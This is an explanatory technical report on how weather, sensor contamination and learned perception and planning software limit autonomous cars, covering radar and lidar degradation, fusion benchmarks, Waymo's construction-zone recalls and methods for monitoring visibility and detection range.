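Rain is less damaging than dense fog, but its effects are harder to interpret. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, in controlled experiments, rain of 45 millimetres per hour cut lidar's recognition distance by about 30% and the number of valid points by 45%. Smith and colleagues found that their target looked dimmer in both heavy rain and fog, but the number of points on it went up. They suspect that a wet surface scatters light in more directions, producing more but weaker echoes. A health check that counted points would have rated this lidar as improving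 while its signal got worse. Their targets were highly reflective panels, however, so ordinary cars may behave differently.

### Radar

Fog droplets are at most about 40 micrometres across, a hundredth of a car radar's wavelength, so they barely disturb its signal. Raindrops can be several millimetres wide, comparable to the wavelength, and they absorb and scatter much more of the signal. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes a second effect, in which rain reflects energy back to the receiver and makes the target harder to detect.

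At the British site, the radar echo from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, a factor of 100, in rain of over 100 millimetres per hour mixed with some hail. The target almost vanished from the radar signal. Smith and colleagues fitted a line to the day's data and found a loss of about 0.16 decibels for each millimetre per hour of rain. By that estimate, rain of 7 millimetres per hour weakens the echo by only about 1 decibel. An accurate estimate matters most in the heaviest rain, but the line fits less well there.

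A layer of water or dirt on the radar's cover can do as much harm as a cloudburst. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, and the signal passes through the cover on its way out and again on its way back. If the cover costs L decibels each way, the detection range shrinks to

10^(−L/20)

of its normal value, which means that 6 decibels halve it. Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, measured such losses at Halmstad University and Volvo Cars by spreading water, dust and mud on a plastic plate. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

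| On the plate | Largest one-way loss | Range left if it covered the whole radar |
|---|---|---|
| Dry dust | 3 dB | 71% |
| Wet mud from fine dust | 13 dB | 22% |
| Thick layer of water | over 20 dB | under 10% |

These losses are worst cases because they come from the thickest patches and because the plate lay flat, which kept the water in place. Much of it would run off the upright cover of a real car. Mud causes more trouble than water in practice because it sticks to a vertical surface and holds moisture. Kang and colleagues measured losses of up to 3 decibels even through mud that looked dry.

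Frost and ice reflect and scatter the radar signal in both directions. A heater can melt them, but the metal in an ordinary heater also blocks the signal, according to *Microwave-transparent metallic metamaterials for autonomous driving safety*, which proposes a patterned metal layer that lets the signal through.

Even fog can weaken a radar echo indirectly. On one March morning at the British site, the echoes from three targets weakened for hours while visibility stayed about the same, and one echo did not recover after the fog cleared. Smith and colleagues attribute the decline to water collecting on the targets and the sensor.

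Simulations usually leave out the effect of bad weather on radar. Panwar and colleagues apply no fog to their radar because of its long wavelength. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) also leaves radar unchanged in both rain and fog, on the grounds that no validated model of its degradation exists and an invented one could bias the results. That is a sensible choice for a benchmark, but such tests can't measure how much protection a real radar gives in bad weather.

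### Grip, lane markings and standing water

A car that sees perfectly can still fail to stop. The braking distance from the motorway example, v² / 2a, depends on how hard the car can brake. On a level road the tyres limit a to μg, so the shortest distance is

d = v² / (2μg),

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and the friction coefficient μ is the largest braking force the tyres can produce as a share of the car's weight. A good asphalt surface might give 0.7 and packed snow 0.3. From 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, the car then needs

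27.8² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81) ≈ 56 metres on the asphalt, and

27.8² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.81) ≈ 131 metres on the snow.

At the point where the first car has stopped, the second is still doing 76 km/h.

Low friction can be a triggering condition even when visibility is good. At 108 km/h and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car in the motorway example needs 153 metres to stop. It can detect a stationary vehicle from at most 150 metres away in clear air, so it would hit the vehicle.

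Friction is difficult to measure in advance because it affects the tyres measurably only once the car brakes, accelerates or turns on the slippery patch. A camera can help by recognising what the surface looks like. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road. When the system detects lower traction, it adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking. Each vehicle also shares the weather conditions it detects with the rest of the fleet in the city, so other cars could receive a warning after one slides.

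Snow hides lane markings from both cameras and lidar, which detects paint by its brightness. A car can still locate the lane with a stored map and precise positioning, but traffic on a snowy road tends to follow the ruts left by earlier vehicles, which may not line up with the lane.

None of the three sensors directly measures the depth of standing water. A camera captures the surface, and smooth water reflects most of a lidar pulse or radar signal away from the car, leaving a gap or weak return that could equally come from a shallow puddle. A flooded underpass can therefore look like a flat, empty, drivable road. The car has to infer the depth from other evidence, such as a road elevation map or how much of other vehicles' wheels is underwater.

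### Which sensors fail together

Fog degrades cameras and lidar together because both depend on light of similar wavelengths. Radar complements either one well, at least until its cover gets wet. Heavy rain degrades all three. At the British site, every type of sensor took time to recover after the downpour, probably because its window or the targets were still wet. A car that estimated sensor reliability from the current rainfall would therefore rely on its sensors again too soon.

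The best evidence from real roads comes from K-Radar, a South Korean dataset of camera, lidar and radar recordings in several kinds of weather. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted its 58 drives by whether rain, snow or fog obscured the camera's view not at all (21 drives), partly (28) or completely (9). They tested two published lidar-and-radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, with and without an added camera. The scores below are average precision for cars seen from above, on a scale from 0 to 100.

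| Camera image | L4DR | L4DR with camera | 3D-LRF | 3D-LRF with camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Partly obscured | 78.4 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| Completely obscured | 59.0 | 55.6 | 38.8 | 25.4 |

The detectors in the columns without a camera did much worse on the drives where the camera's image was useless. The weather that blinded the camera had evidently also degraded the lidar, the radar or both, a common cause like the fog in the two-camera example.

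The size of the drop is less certain because there were only nine drives, and their scenes differed in more than weather. L4DR scored 89.7 in fog and 76.8 in normal weather, a difference that reflects the traffic on those drives more than the fog. Still, both detectors did worst in sleet and heavy snow, which can coat every sensor on the car.

Adding an obscured camera made detection worse because the combined software could not reliably detect that part of its input was useless. Park and colleagues trained a network to estimate which pixels are reliable and suppress the rest. With this addition, L4DR scored 82.1 when the image was partly obscured, better than without a camera. When the image was completely obscured, it scored 59.0, the same as lidar and radar alone. Ignoring a bad sensor prevents it from making detection worse, but the remaining sensors are still exposed to the same weather.

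### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The two best-known robotaxi developers in the United States disagree about which sensors a driverless car needs. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, once called lidar a "fool's errand". Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) reports his remark alongside Waymo's reply.

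Musk argues that because people drive by sight on roads designed for human eyes, cameras should be enough if the software is good enough. Cameras are also cheap, which matters to a company that wants to build cars in large numbers. Musk has also argued that adding lidar or radar can reduce safety, because when either disagrees with the cameras, the software has to select which reading to use.

In a keynote reported in *Waymo Co-CEO Challenges Tesla's (NASDAQ: TSLA) Camera-Only Robotaxi Approach* (Prior, 2026), Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov sharply contrasted his company's combined sensors with Tesla's reliance on cameras. Waymo bases its case for combined sensors on more than 200 million miles of driving, according to the Chinese financial news item *Waymo警告特斯拉纯视觉不安全 自动驾驶多传感器更可靠* (中财网, 2026). It also objects to Tesla's plan to develop driver assistance into full self-driving, which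 it calls a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). That objection has some force in bad weather, because a supervising driver can take over when the cameras capture only grey. A good record with supervision therefore reveals little about how the car would cope alone.

The measurements give some support to Musk's point about sensor disagreement. In the K-Radar tests, an obscured camera made a lidar and radar system perform worse. But the camera was the misleading sensor, and suppressing its bad pixels removed nearly all of the harm. Disagreement can also be useful, because a car with only one kind of sensor is less likely to detect that it can no longer perceive its surroundings.

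The benefit of adding a second or third kind of sensor varies widely. On K-Radar, adding lidar to one camera and radar system raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4, with gains in every type of weather. In the *FogDrive* simulation, adding radar to a camera and lidar raised the score by only about one point out of 100. The gain was no larger in thick fog than in thin fog, even though fog did not affect the simulated radar. That radar faced only forwards and covered fewer than half of the labelled vehicles, so the result probably understates how much radar can help.

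These scores may also understate how useful cameras are. K-Radar counts a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true one overlap by at least half of their combined area. For a car 4.5 metres long, an otherwise perfect box fails if it is more than 1.5 metres too near or too far. Cameras are poor at judging distance, but a detection that places a car at 57 metres when it is 60 metres ahead would fail this test and still be useful for deciding whether to brake. The study includes no camera-only system, so it doesn't show whether cameras alone are enough.

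Comparing camera-only cars with human drivers doesn't settle the dispute either. People also see badly in fog, and careful drivers slow down. A camera-only car could do the same if it could detect how far its cameras can see, an ability under scrutiny in a US investigation of Tesla's visibility detection. Radar might let a car keep moving at a speed that would be reckless with cameras alone. The dispute is therefore partly about safety and partly about how often a robotaxi can acceptably stay off the road.

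Waymo says its cars already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that heating elements and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear so that the cars needn't pull over. To prepare for snow, it has driven tens of thousands of miles in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, practised losing traction on closed courses, and simulated rare events such as a snowfall in New Orleans. Waymo gives no detection ranges or failure rates for any of these conditions, and its snow mileage is small compared with the more than 100 million fully autonomous miles it reported at the time. It plans to set guidelines for when its vehicles will operate based on local conditions, so it could still keep them off the road in the worst weather.

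## How learned driving software fails without a fault

Even in clear weather with clean sensors, the software has to interpret the scene. In spring 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times, and the filing for the recall that followed mentions neither bad weather nor a broken part. The cars' software either failed to recognise the zones or prioritised something else.

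### A specification made of examples

An engineer can specify a brake controller exactly, for example by stating how quickly the pressure must reach a given value. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Developers instead collect images, label what they contain, and adjust the network's internal numbers to reduce its average error:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

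Here xᵢ is one of n images, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ) is the network's output, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the output and the label. The formula constrains the network only at those n images, so two networks can fit all of them equally well and still give different outputs for the next one.

A trained network's closest equivalent to a specification is a set of labelled examples and perhaps some statistical targets, such as detecting 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand still meets that target, so a single miss does not violate it.

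Standard software tests don't help much either. Testers of conventional code measure how many lines and branches their tests execute, but a typical image network performs the same multiplications on every picture, so a single test image can execute nearly all of its code.

The later stages of driving software, prediction and planning, are even harder to specify. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that a perception error is a difference from what is on the road, but prediction and planning have no such reference. If a car ahead might turn or go straight, a good prediction covers both possibilities, and it isn't wrong just because the car then turns. Engineers can judge a plan only by its quality or by how far it departs from a policy they want.

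### Unfamiliar inputs and rare cases

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data a model was trained on. When the whole mix of inputs changes, as it does in a new city or season, engineers call the change distribution shift. A good average score on the old mix is then weak evidence of how the model will perform on the new one. Panwar and colleagues created such a shift when they trained their detector on clear images and tested it in simulated fog.

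Sometimes each object is familiar and only the arrangement is new. A network may have learned from thousands of traffic cones along the edge of a road but very few placed diagonally across a lane to close it.

Rare situations are a problem because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. A car then meets one of them every 100,000 miles. A fleet that has driven 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo reports, has met each kind twice on average. If the encounters are random, the share of kinds it has never met is

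e^(−2) ≈ 0.135,

or about 135 of the 1,000. Many of the others will have appeared only once or twice, which may not be enough to learn from.

### Confident wrong answers

A person who sees something strange on the road usually knows that it is strange. A standard classifier has no such reaction. It computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into confidences with the softmax function:

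pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose the classes are car, cyclist and pedestrian, and an image of a mattress on the road produces scores of 4, 1 and 0. The confidence that the mattress is a car is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.94.

The three confidences always add up to 1, so this classifier can't indicate that an object fits none of its classes. If another odd image doubles all three scores, the highest confidence rises to 0.997, although the network has no more information about mattresses than before. The planner might then choose a path that assumes the mattress will keep moving like a vehicle. Out-of-distribution detectors are separate checks meant to flag unfamiliar inputs like these.

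Developers can test whether confidences are honest on average. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%. But an average can hide the cases that matter most. If 95% of the test images are clear and 5% are foggy, the classifier could be right 92% of the time in clear air and only 52% of the time in fog:

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90

It would pass the test, yet in fog a confidence of 90% would mean little more than a coin toss.

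A missed object usually has no confidence value by the time the planner receives the object list. Detectors typically produce many candidate objects and discard those below a confidence threshold, so they might discard a car in the lane with a confidence of 0.3.

### Ten misses in a row

Missing an object in one frame (a single camera image or lidar sweep) rarely matters, because the car can brake slightly harder once the object reappears. A series of misses can be dangerous, yet developers often describe a detector by its accuracy on single frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, of the University of Waterloo and the car-parts supplier Denso, argue that ISO 21448 lacks the concepts to describe errors that become dangerous only in sequence. Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds those concepts.

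In STEAM, a *hazardous error sequence* is a series of errors over time that results from a functional insufficiency and leads to hazardous behaviour. A *hazardous error pattern* describes a class of such sequences by their timing and size. For example, a pattern might cover every approach to an obstacle in which the detector misses it for more than two seconds in total, whether in one stretch or several. One sequence can also cause others in later stages of the software. If an object keeps flickering in and out of the list of detected objects, the prediction software may never estimate its speed well, leaving the planner with a poor forecast.

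Accuracy on single frames reveals little about how often these sequences occur. Take a detector that misses an object in 5% of frames. If every frame is independent of the others, the probability that it misses ten particular frames in a row is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001,

or about one in ten trillion. Now suppose that each miss is followed by another 90% of the time. The probability becomes

0.05 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.019,

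or about 2%. The overall miss rate can still be 5%, as long as a miss follows a detection only about once in 190 frames. The second assumption is closer to reality, because consecutive frames show nearly the same object from the same angle in the same light. A third detector that misses 10% of frames independently looks twice as bad on paper, but it would miss ten in a row only once in ten billion.

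Whether ten misses are dangerous depends on when they happen. In the motorway example, the car needs half of its 150-metre detection range to stop. If its detector processes ten frames a second, the car moves 3 metres per frame and has about 25 frames in which to find the obstacle. Ten misses at the start do no harm. Braking begins too late only if the detector misses all 25, which has a probability of

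0.05 × 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose MoSAFE, a systematic method for this kind of calculation. It works backwards from a harmful event, through models of the car and the road, to find every error sequence that could cause it. Where finding the exact set is too difficult, the method includes some harmless sequences to avoid missing any dangerous ones. The resulting requirement limits how often the detector may produce a dangerous sequence, which is more useful than a target for single frames. To check such a requirement, developers need long labelled recordings of approaches to obstacles, since a collection of unrelated images contains no sequences.

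STEAM also separates conditions that affect the software's input from conditions that make a mistake harmful. An obstacle's colour can affect whether a camera system detects it but doesn't change the harm in a crash. Low friction can increase the harm without affecting detection. The presence of the obstacle affects both. STEAM uses the term "triggering condition" only for conditions that affect the input, so an icy road that looks dry to the camera would not count, even though it makes late braking much worse.

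### Correct perception, wrong decision

A car can detect everything around it and still do the wrong thing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, or were about to, and then drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded in its stop arm. The cars had evidently detected the bus, but they may have lost track of its lights or misapplied the rule about when to move again.

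Another Waymo recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car obeyed the officer's directions, but that something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. An object list without the officer would have accurately reflected what the sensors could detect at that moment, but a human driver would have remembered the instruction.

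Planning errors can also come from how software weighs one danger against another. Suppose a planner gives each possible path penalty points and chooses the path with the fewest. Passing close to a slow lorry adds 10 points, and crossing a line of cones adds 6. If no other path has fewer points, the car drives through the cones, even though its perception and arithmetic are both correct.

Raising the penalty for hitting cones to a million would stop this, but then the car would not swerve through them even to avoid a pedestrian. The right penalty depends on what is behind the cones and how serious the other danger is. Engineers have to anticipate such conflicts or train a model on examples of how to resolve them, and either approach can miss some conflicts.

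### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone recalls involve both kinds of error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, begins with six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced operational measures to improve the response to closures.

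On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a ride that month in which a robotaxi carrying a couple sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. None of the 13 events caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

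The remedy was mainly new software. According to an amended filing of 2 July, also published by NHTSA, the update improves recognition of freeway construction zones and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. Updated cars slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and to let remote staff give more help to cars that enter them. It began installing the update on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

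The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (filing, quoted in Wilkins). The filing lists three more events on 9 November.

The date of the last three events determines whether they happened despite that update. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) says three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, a day before the update. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, says this happened "last week", which fits the filing's date of 9 November but not 5 November. The filing's date is therefore more likely to be right, which would mean the update did not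 prevent these three entries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action, KQED reports. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

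On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one involving officers directing traffic and the other involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo had completed an update to remedy the first on 6 November. Claims Journal reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the second. For now, the cars stay off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

### What the cars perceived and what they decided

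According to the June filing, the Phoenix events happened because the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. The filing gives two possible causes for the Bay Area events: the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. It doesn't name those hazards or state how many of the seven cars made each mistake, but the remedy covers both mistakes.

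Wilkins quotes a similar description of the autumn events that also names two failures, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The article attributes the phrase to the DMV but links to the recall filing.

| Case | Perception | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 recall | Detected the bus, may have lost track of its lights | Drove on too early |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Did not recognise the closure signs | No separate error described |
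| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | May not have recognised the zone | May have put other hazards first |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Recognised them improperly | Failed to avoid them |
| Officer directing traffic, November 2026 recall | Lost sight of the officer | Apparently stopped following the instruction |

A better detector would help with the Phoenix ramps, but it would not fix a planner that rates cones as the lesser danger. A monitor has to cover both problems, and checking image quality would not catch either one.

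Waymo reported on the recall form that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. Unlike a loose plug, which affects one car, a software weakness is present in every car that runs the same software. Seven cars made the mistake on 18 May and three more on 9 November, presumably because they encountered the same layouts. This resembles a common-cause failure, except that it affects a fleet instead of the channels inside one vehicle. Waymo left the form's field for any warning that can occur beforehand blank.

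Reports disagree about how many vehicles these recalls cover. The June filing lists 3,871, all with Waymo's fifth-generation system and capable of driverless freeway travel. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* rounds this to nearly 3,900. For November, Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles, with both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that also gives 3,871 for November, probably repeating the June figure. The difference of 617 can't be taken as the number of sixth-generation vehicles, because the fleet may also have grown between the recalls.

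### Where a monitor can attach

Waymo's "and/or" shows how hard it can be to separate perception from decision. It is even harder when a single network is trained end to end, from sensor data to planned path, as some developers do. Such a network has internal signals that correspond in some way to objects and lanes, but it doesn't have to produce a list of them that engineers can read.

An advantage of an end-to-end network is that a faint shape in the fog can still make the path a little more cautious. In a system with separate stages, the same shape never reaches the planner if it falls below the detector's threshold. The drawback is that an end-to-end network has fewer places to attach monitors.

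| Place | Separate stages | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Check image quality and familiarity | The same checks work |
| Object list | Compare it with another sensor's list | There may be no list |
| Predictions | Compare them with what other cars then do | There may be none to read |
| Planned path | Test it against the object list | Test it against a separate world model |

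Developers can train an end-to-end network to also output a list of the objects it detects. The list helps engineers examine the network's behaviour, but the path it plans doesn't necessarily depend on the list. The network could list a stationary car and still plan a path through it, or omit the car and steer around it. A monitor that checks only the list could approve a dangerous path or reject a safe one.

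The planned path is the most dependable place to attach a monitor, because every system has to produce one. But the monitor needs its own representation of the road. If that comes from another learned model with similar training data, both models may miss the same object. Gottschalk and colleagues, for example, trained networks whose errors were correlated.

### How weather and model limits combine

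Fog reduces the information in an image and makes it less like the training data. In the thickest simulated fog, training on foggy images recovered about nine tenths of the lost detection score, so most of the loss came from a lack of foggy training images, not from missing information. The recovered share is probably smaller in real fog, which varies more.

The two effects multiply in the motorway example. Suppose a lighter fog cuts the detection range from 150 to 100 metres. The car still needs 75 metres to stop, so it now has about 8 frames in which to find the obstacle instead of 25. With the same detector, the probability of missing all of them is

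0.05 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%.

Now suppose the fog is also unfamiliar to the detector, so that it misses 20% of frames and each miss is followed by another 95% of the time. The probability becomes

0.2 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

In this invented example, a shorter range and a somewhat worse model together make a late stop 35 times as likely as in clear air. Testing only the sensor's range, or only the model on clear images, would miss most of this increase.

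Driving software can also make a poor decision in bad weather. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed for possible flooding on a 40 mph road but did not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

### More data and larger models

The argument that these failures will pass as developers train larger models on more driving has some merit. Training on fog clearly helped the simulated detector. Lessons from one car can also reach a whole fleet. Waymo updated all its driverless-capable cars within two weeks in June, which no one could do with human drivers. Rivers notes that the company reports 95% fewer serious crashes for its cars than for human drivers. Models trained broadly on images and text may also recognise things that rarely appear in driving data, such as an officer's improvised gesture.

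The benefit of more driving data depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are and how often each occurs. In the earlier example, with 1,000 kinds, doubling the fleet's experience to 400 million miles would cut the number it has never met from about 135 to 18. But suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. A car would still meet one of them every 100,000 miles, but the fleet would not have met 98% of the kinds after 200 million miles, or 96% after 400 million. Nobody knows which example is closer to real roads. Simulation can fill some of the gaps for situations that developers think of.

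The Waymo recalls challenge the optimistic view because road crews routinely close freeway lanes and mark them with cones designed to be noticed. Waymo had more than 200 million miles of driving to learn from and a recent recall on the same subject, yet 11 more events followed in the autumn. The recalls don't prove that more data can't solve the problem, since Waymo's remedies were software updates and operational changes, not a test of a much larger model. The June filing also gives no freeway mileage from which to calculate a rate, so the cars might have passed thousands of closures correctly for each one they entered.

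Some limits don't depend on the size of the model. If fog leaves no usable trace of a car in the image, no network can find it there. When avoiding one danger increases another, developers still have to choose which behaviour to reward in training. More examples of human driving won't settle that choice if the humans in them also cut through cones or pass school buses.

Fixes for learned software also need evidence that they work. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus update had failed, in a query covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Claims Journal reported that most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

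## Monitoring visibility and sensor degradation

Poor visibility is easier to monitor than a misjudged construction zone, because fog, glare and dirt change the sensor data in ways that engineers can measure. The difficulty is inferring from those measurements what the car can still detect, early enough for someone to act. A vehicle can combine several monitors, each with its own gaps.

| Monitor | Input | Output | Main blind spot |
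|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage check | Successive images or echoes | Share of the view that is covered | Thin films that blur the whole view evenly |
| Saturation check | Pixel values | Size and position of washed-out areas | Small patches that hide a distant object |
| Visibility from contrast | Brightness of road markings at known distances | Visibility in metres | Night, snow-covered roads, fog further ahead |
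| Visibility from lidar | Strength and distance of echoes | Visibility in metres | Spray and wet roads that resemble fog |
| Detection-range check | Distance at which known objects first appear | Achieved range as a share of expected range | Roads with nothing to detect |
| Rain sensor | Infrared light reflected inside the windscreen | Wetness of one patch of glass | Water on other sensors and on the road |
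| Friction estimate | Wheel speeds and acceleration | Minimum grip available | The road ahead |
| Outside weather data | Weather stations, forecasts, other vehicles | Conditions by place and time | Local or very recent changes |
| ODD check | All of the above | Inside or outside the ODD | Conditions that no limit mentions |

### Blocked lenses and saturated pixels

As a car drives, the scene moves across the camera image, but mud on the lens stays in the same place. A blockage check flags patches that barely change over several seconds of driving or that contain no sharp edges. A clear sky also produces smooth, unchanging patches, so the check can flag a clean lens. Waiting longer before raising an alarm reduces these false alarms but also delays real ones.

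A thin film is harder to detect because it has no visible outline. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, a critical article in the trade press, reports that condensation can form between the lens and the outer cover of Tesla's cameras, and that the car sometimes doesn't detect it.

Radar allows a similar check. If the sensor receives no echoes from the road, the roadside or traffic for some time, water or ice may be covering it, although an empty desert road could also return almost no echoes.

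A saturation check counts the pixels that have reached their maximum value. The total can be misleading, because a small patch of glare in the wrong place is enough to hide a car. Suppose a camera has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees. A car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, 100 metres ahead, covers about

30 × 25 = 750 pixels,

or 0.04% of the image. A check that reacts only when 5% of the image is saturated would miss a patch of glare over that car. It would also raise an alarm for a bright sky that hides nothing. Saturated pixels therefore need to count for more when they lie over the lane ahead.

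### Visibility from contrast and echoes

Fog adds the same veil of light to a white lane marking and to the asphalt beside it. Subtracting one brightness from the other removes the veil, and the difference that remains shrinks with distance by the factor e^(−αd), where α is the density of the fog. Suppose the difference is 60 units for a marking 20 metres away and 18 units for one 40 metres away. Then

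α = ln(60 / 18) / (40 − 20) ≈ 0.06 per metre,

which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres.

This works only if both markings are equally freshly painted and equally lit. At night, headlights illuminate the nearer one more strongly, and worn paint on the farther one would look like fog. The markings can't be compared if snow covers the road.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it also works in the dark. The monitor can estimate visibility by measuring how strongly nearby droplets and the road surface further away echo the lidar pulse. But spray and exhaust fumes also produce close echoes, and wet asphalt reflects much of the pulse away from the car, which weakens the road's echo even in clear air.

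Both methods measure the air near the car, so a visibility reading of 300 metres doesn't rule out a dense fog bank 400 metres ahead. Detection range depends partly on the detector's training as well as on visibility, so developers have to measure how visibility affects each detector and repeat the measurement whenever they retrain one.

### Expected and achieved detection range

Another approach measures detection range directly. Suppose a car's detector normally finds a road sign on its stored map from 120 metres away, but today finds it only at 55 metres, 46% of the expected range. The cause could be fog, a dirty lens or a weakness in the detector. The check responds to all of these, as well as to causes that nobody designed a specific monitor for.

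The map matters because a car's own record of detections leaves out the objects it missed. If fog hides nine dark cars and the detector finds a tenth, with bright lights, at 90 metres, the record contains only that one detection, at a range that looks adequate.

Road signs are large and reflective, so the detection range for a dark car is probably shorter. The check can also be slow. If signs stand 200 metres apart, a car at 30 metres per second passes one about every 7 seconds. A lorry can hide any single sign, so the software might wait for three late detections in a row. The third would come about 13 seconds and 400 metres after the first.

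A different type of sensor can replace the map. If radar tracks a car from 120 metres but the camera detects it only at 50, the camera's range has probably shrunk. This comparison needs traffic, and it is less useful when the weather degrades both sensors.

### Rain, grip and outside weather data

A typical rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen at an angle. Dry glass reflects the light back to the sensor, while drops on the outside let some of it escape. The sensor only detects water on a few square centimetres of glass, so it registers spray from a lorry on a dry day as rain and can't measure the film of water on a radar cover.

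Wheel speeds and acceleration reveal how much grip the tyres are using, which is usually much less than the grip available. If a car brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared without sliding, the friction coefficient must be at least

1 / 9.81 ≈ 0.10.

Good asphalt and packed snow both pass that test, so the car also needs other clues, such as the air temperature.

Weather stations, forecasts and reports from other vehicles can warn a car of poor visibility several kilometres in advance, but they lack detail. Fog drifting at 3 metres per second moves 1.8 kilometres in ten minutes, so a ten-minute-old report may describe the wrong stretch of road. Forecasts also don't cover very local hazards, such as the dust behind a tractor. Glare is more predictable because the time, the place and the direction of the road determine the sun's position relative to the camera. A car can prepare for low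 sun before it rounds a bend, although it can't predict every cloud or reflection.

### Checking conditions against the ODD

An ODD check compares these estimates with the limits of the ODD, so the limits have to be measurable. Software can test whether the detection range is at least 90 metres, but it can't test a limit like "no dense fog".

Separate limits can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the ODD requires a detection range of at least 90 metres and a friction coefficient of at least 0.35. A car with a range of 100 metres and a coefficient of 0.4 satisfies both. At 108 km/h, however, it needs

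30² / (2 × 0.4 × 9.81) ≈ 115 metres

to stop. A better check would compare the current stopping distance with the current detection range. It would also allow for error. If the range is 100 metres give or take 30, the cautious figure is 70.

No version of this check covers a condition that the developers left out of the ODD's limits and that no other monitor responds to.

### Ten seconds and 225 metres

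A correct warning can still come too late. When a human has to take over, the system must recognise the problem, decide what to do and issue an alert, and the driver must then respond. The times below are invented examples for a car travelling at 30 metres per second.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that visibility has dropped | 1 s | 30 m |
| Decide whether to continue | 0.5 s | 15 m |
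| Issue an alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver looks up, understands the scene and brakes | 3 s | 90 m |
| Car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² | 5 s | 75 m |
| Total | 10 s | 225 m |

If fog hides a stationary car until it is 60 metres away, that car is two seconds away when the detector finds it. Even if the system braked immediately, it would hit the car at about 48 km/h. A driver who needs three seconds to respond to an alert would hit it before touching the brake. The system therefore has to alert the driver when it detects fog, before it detects any obstacle.

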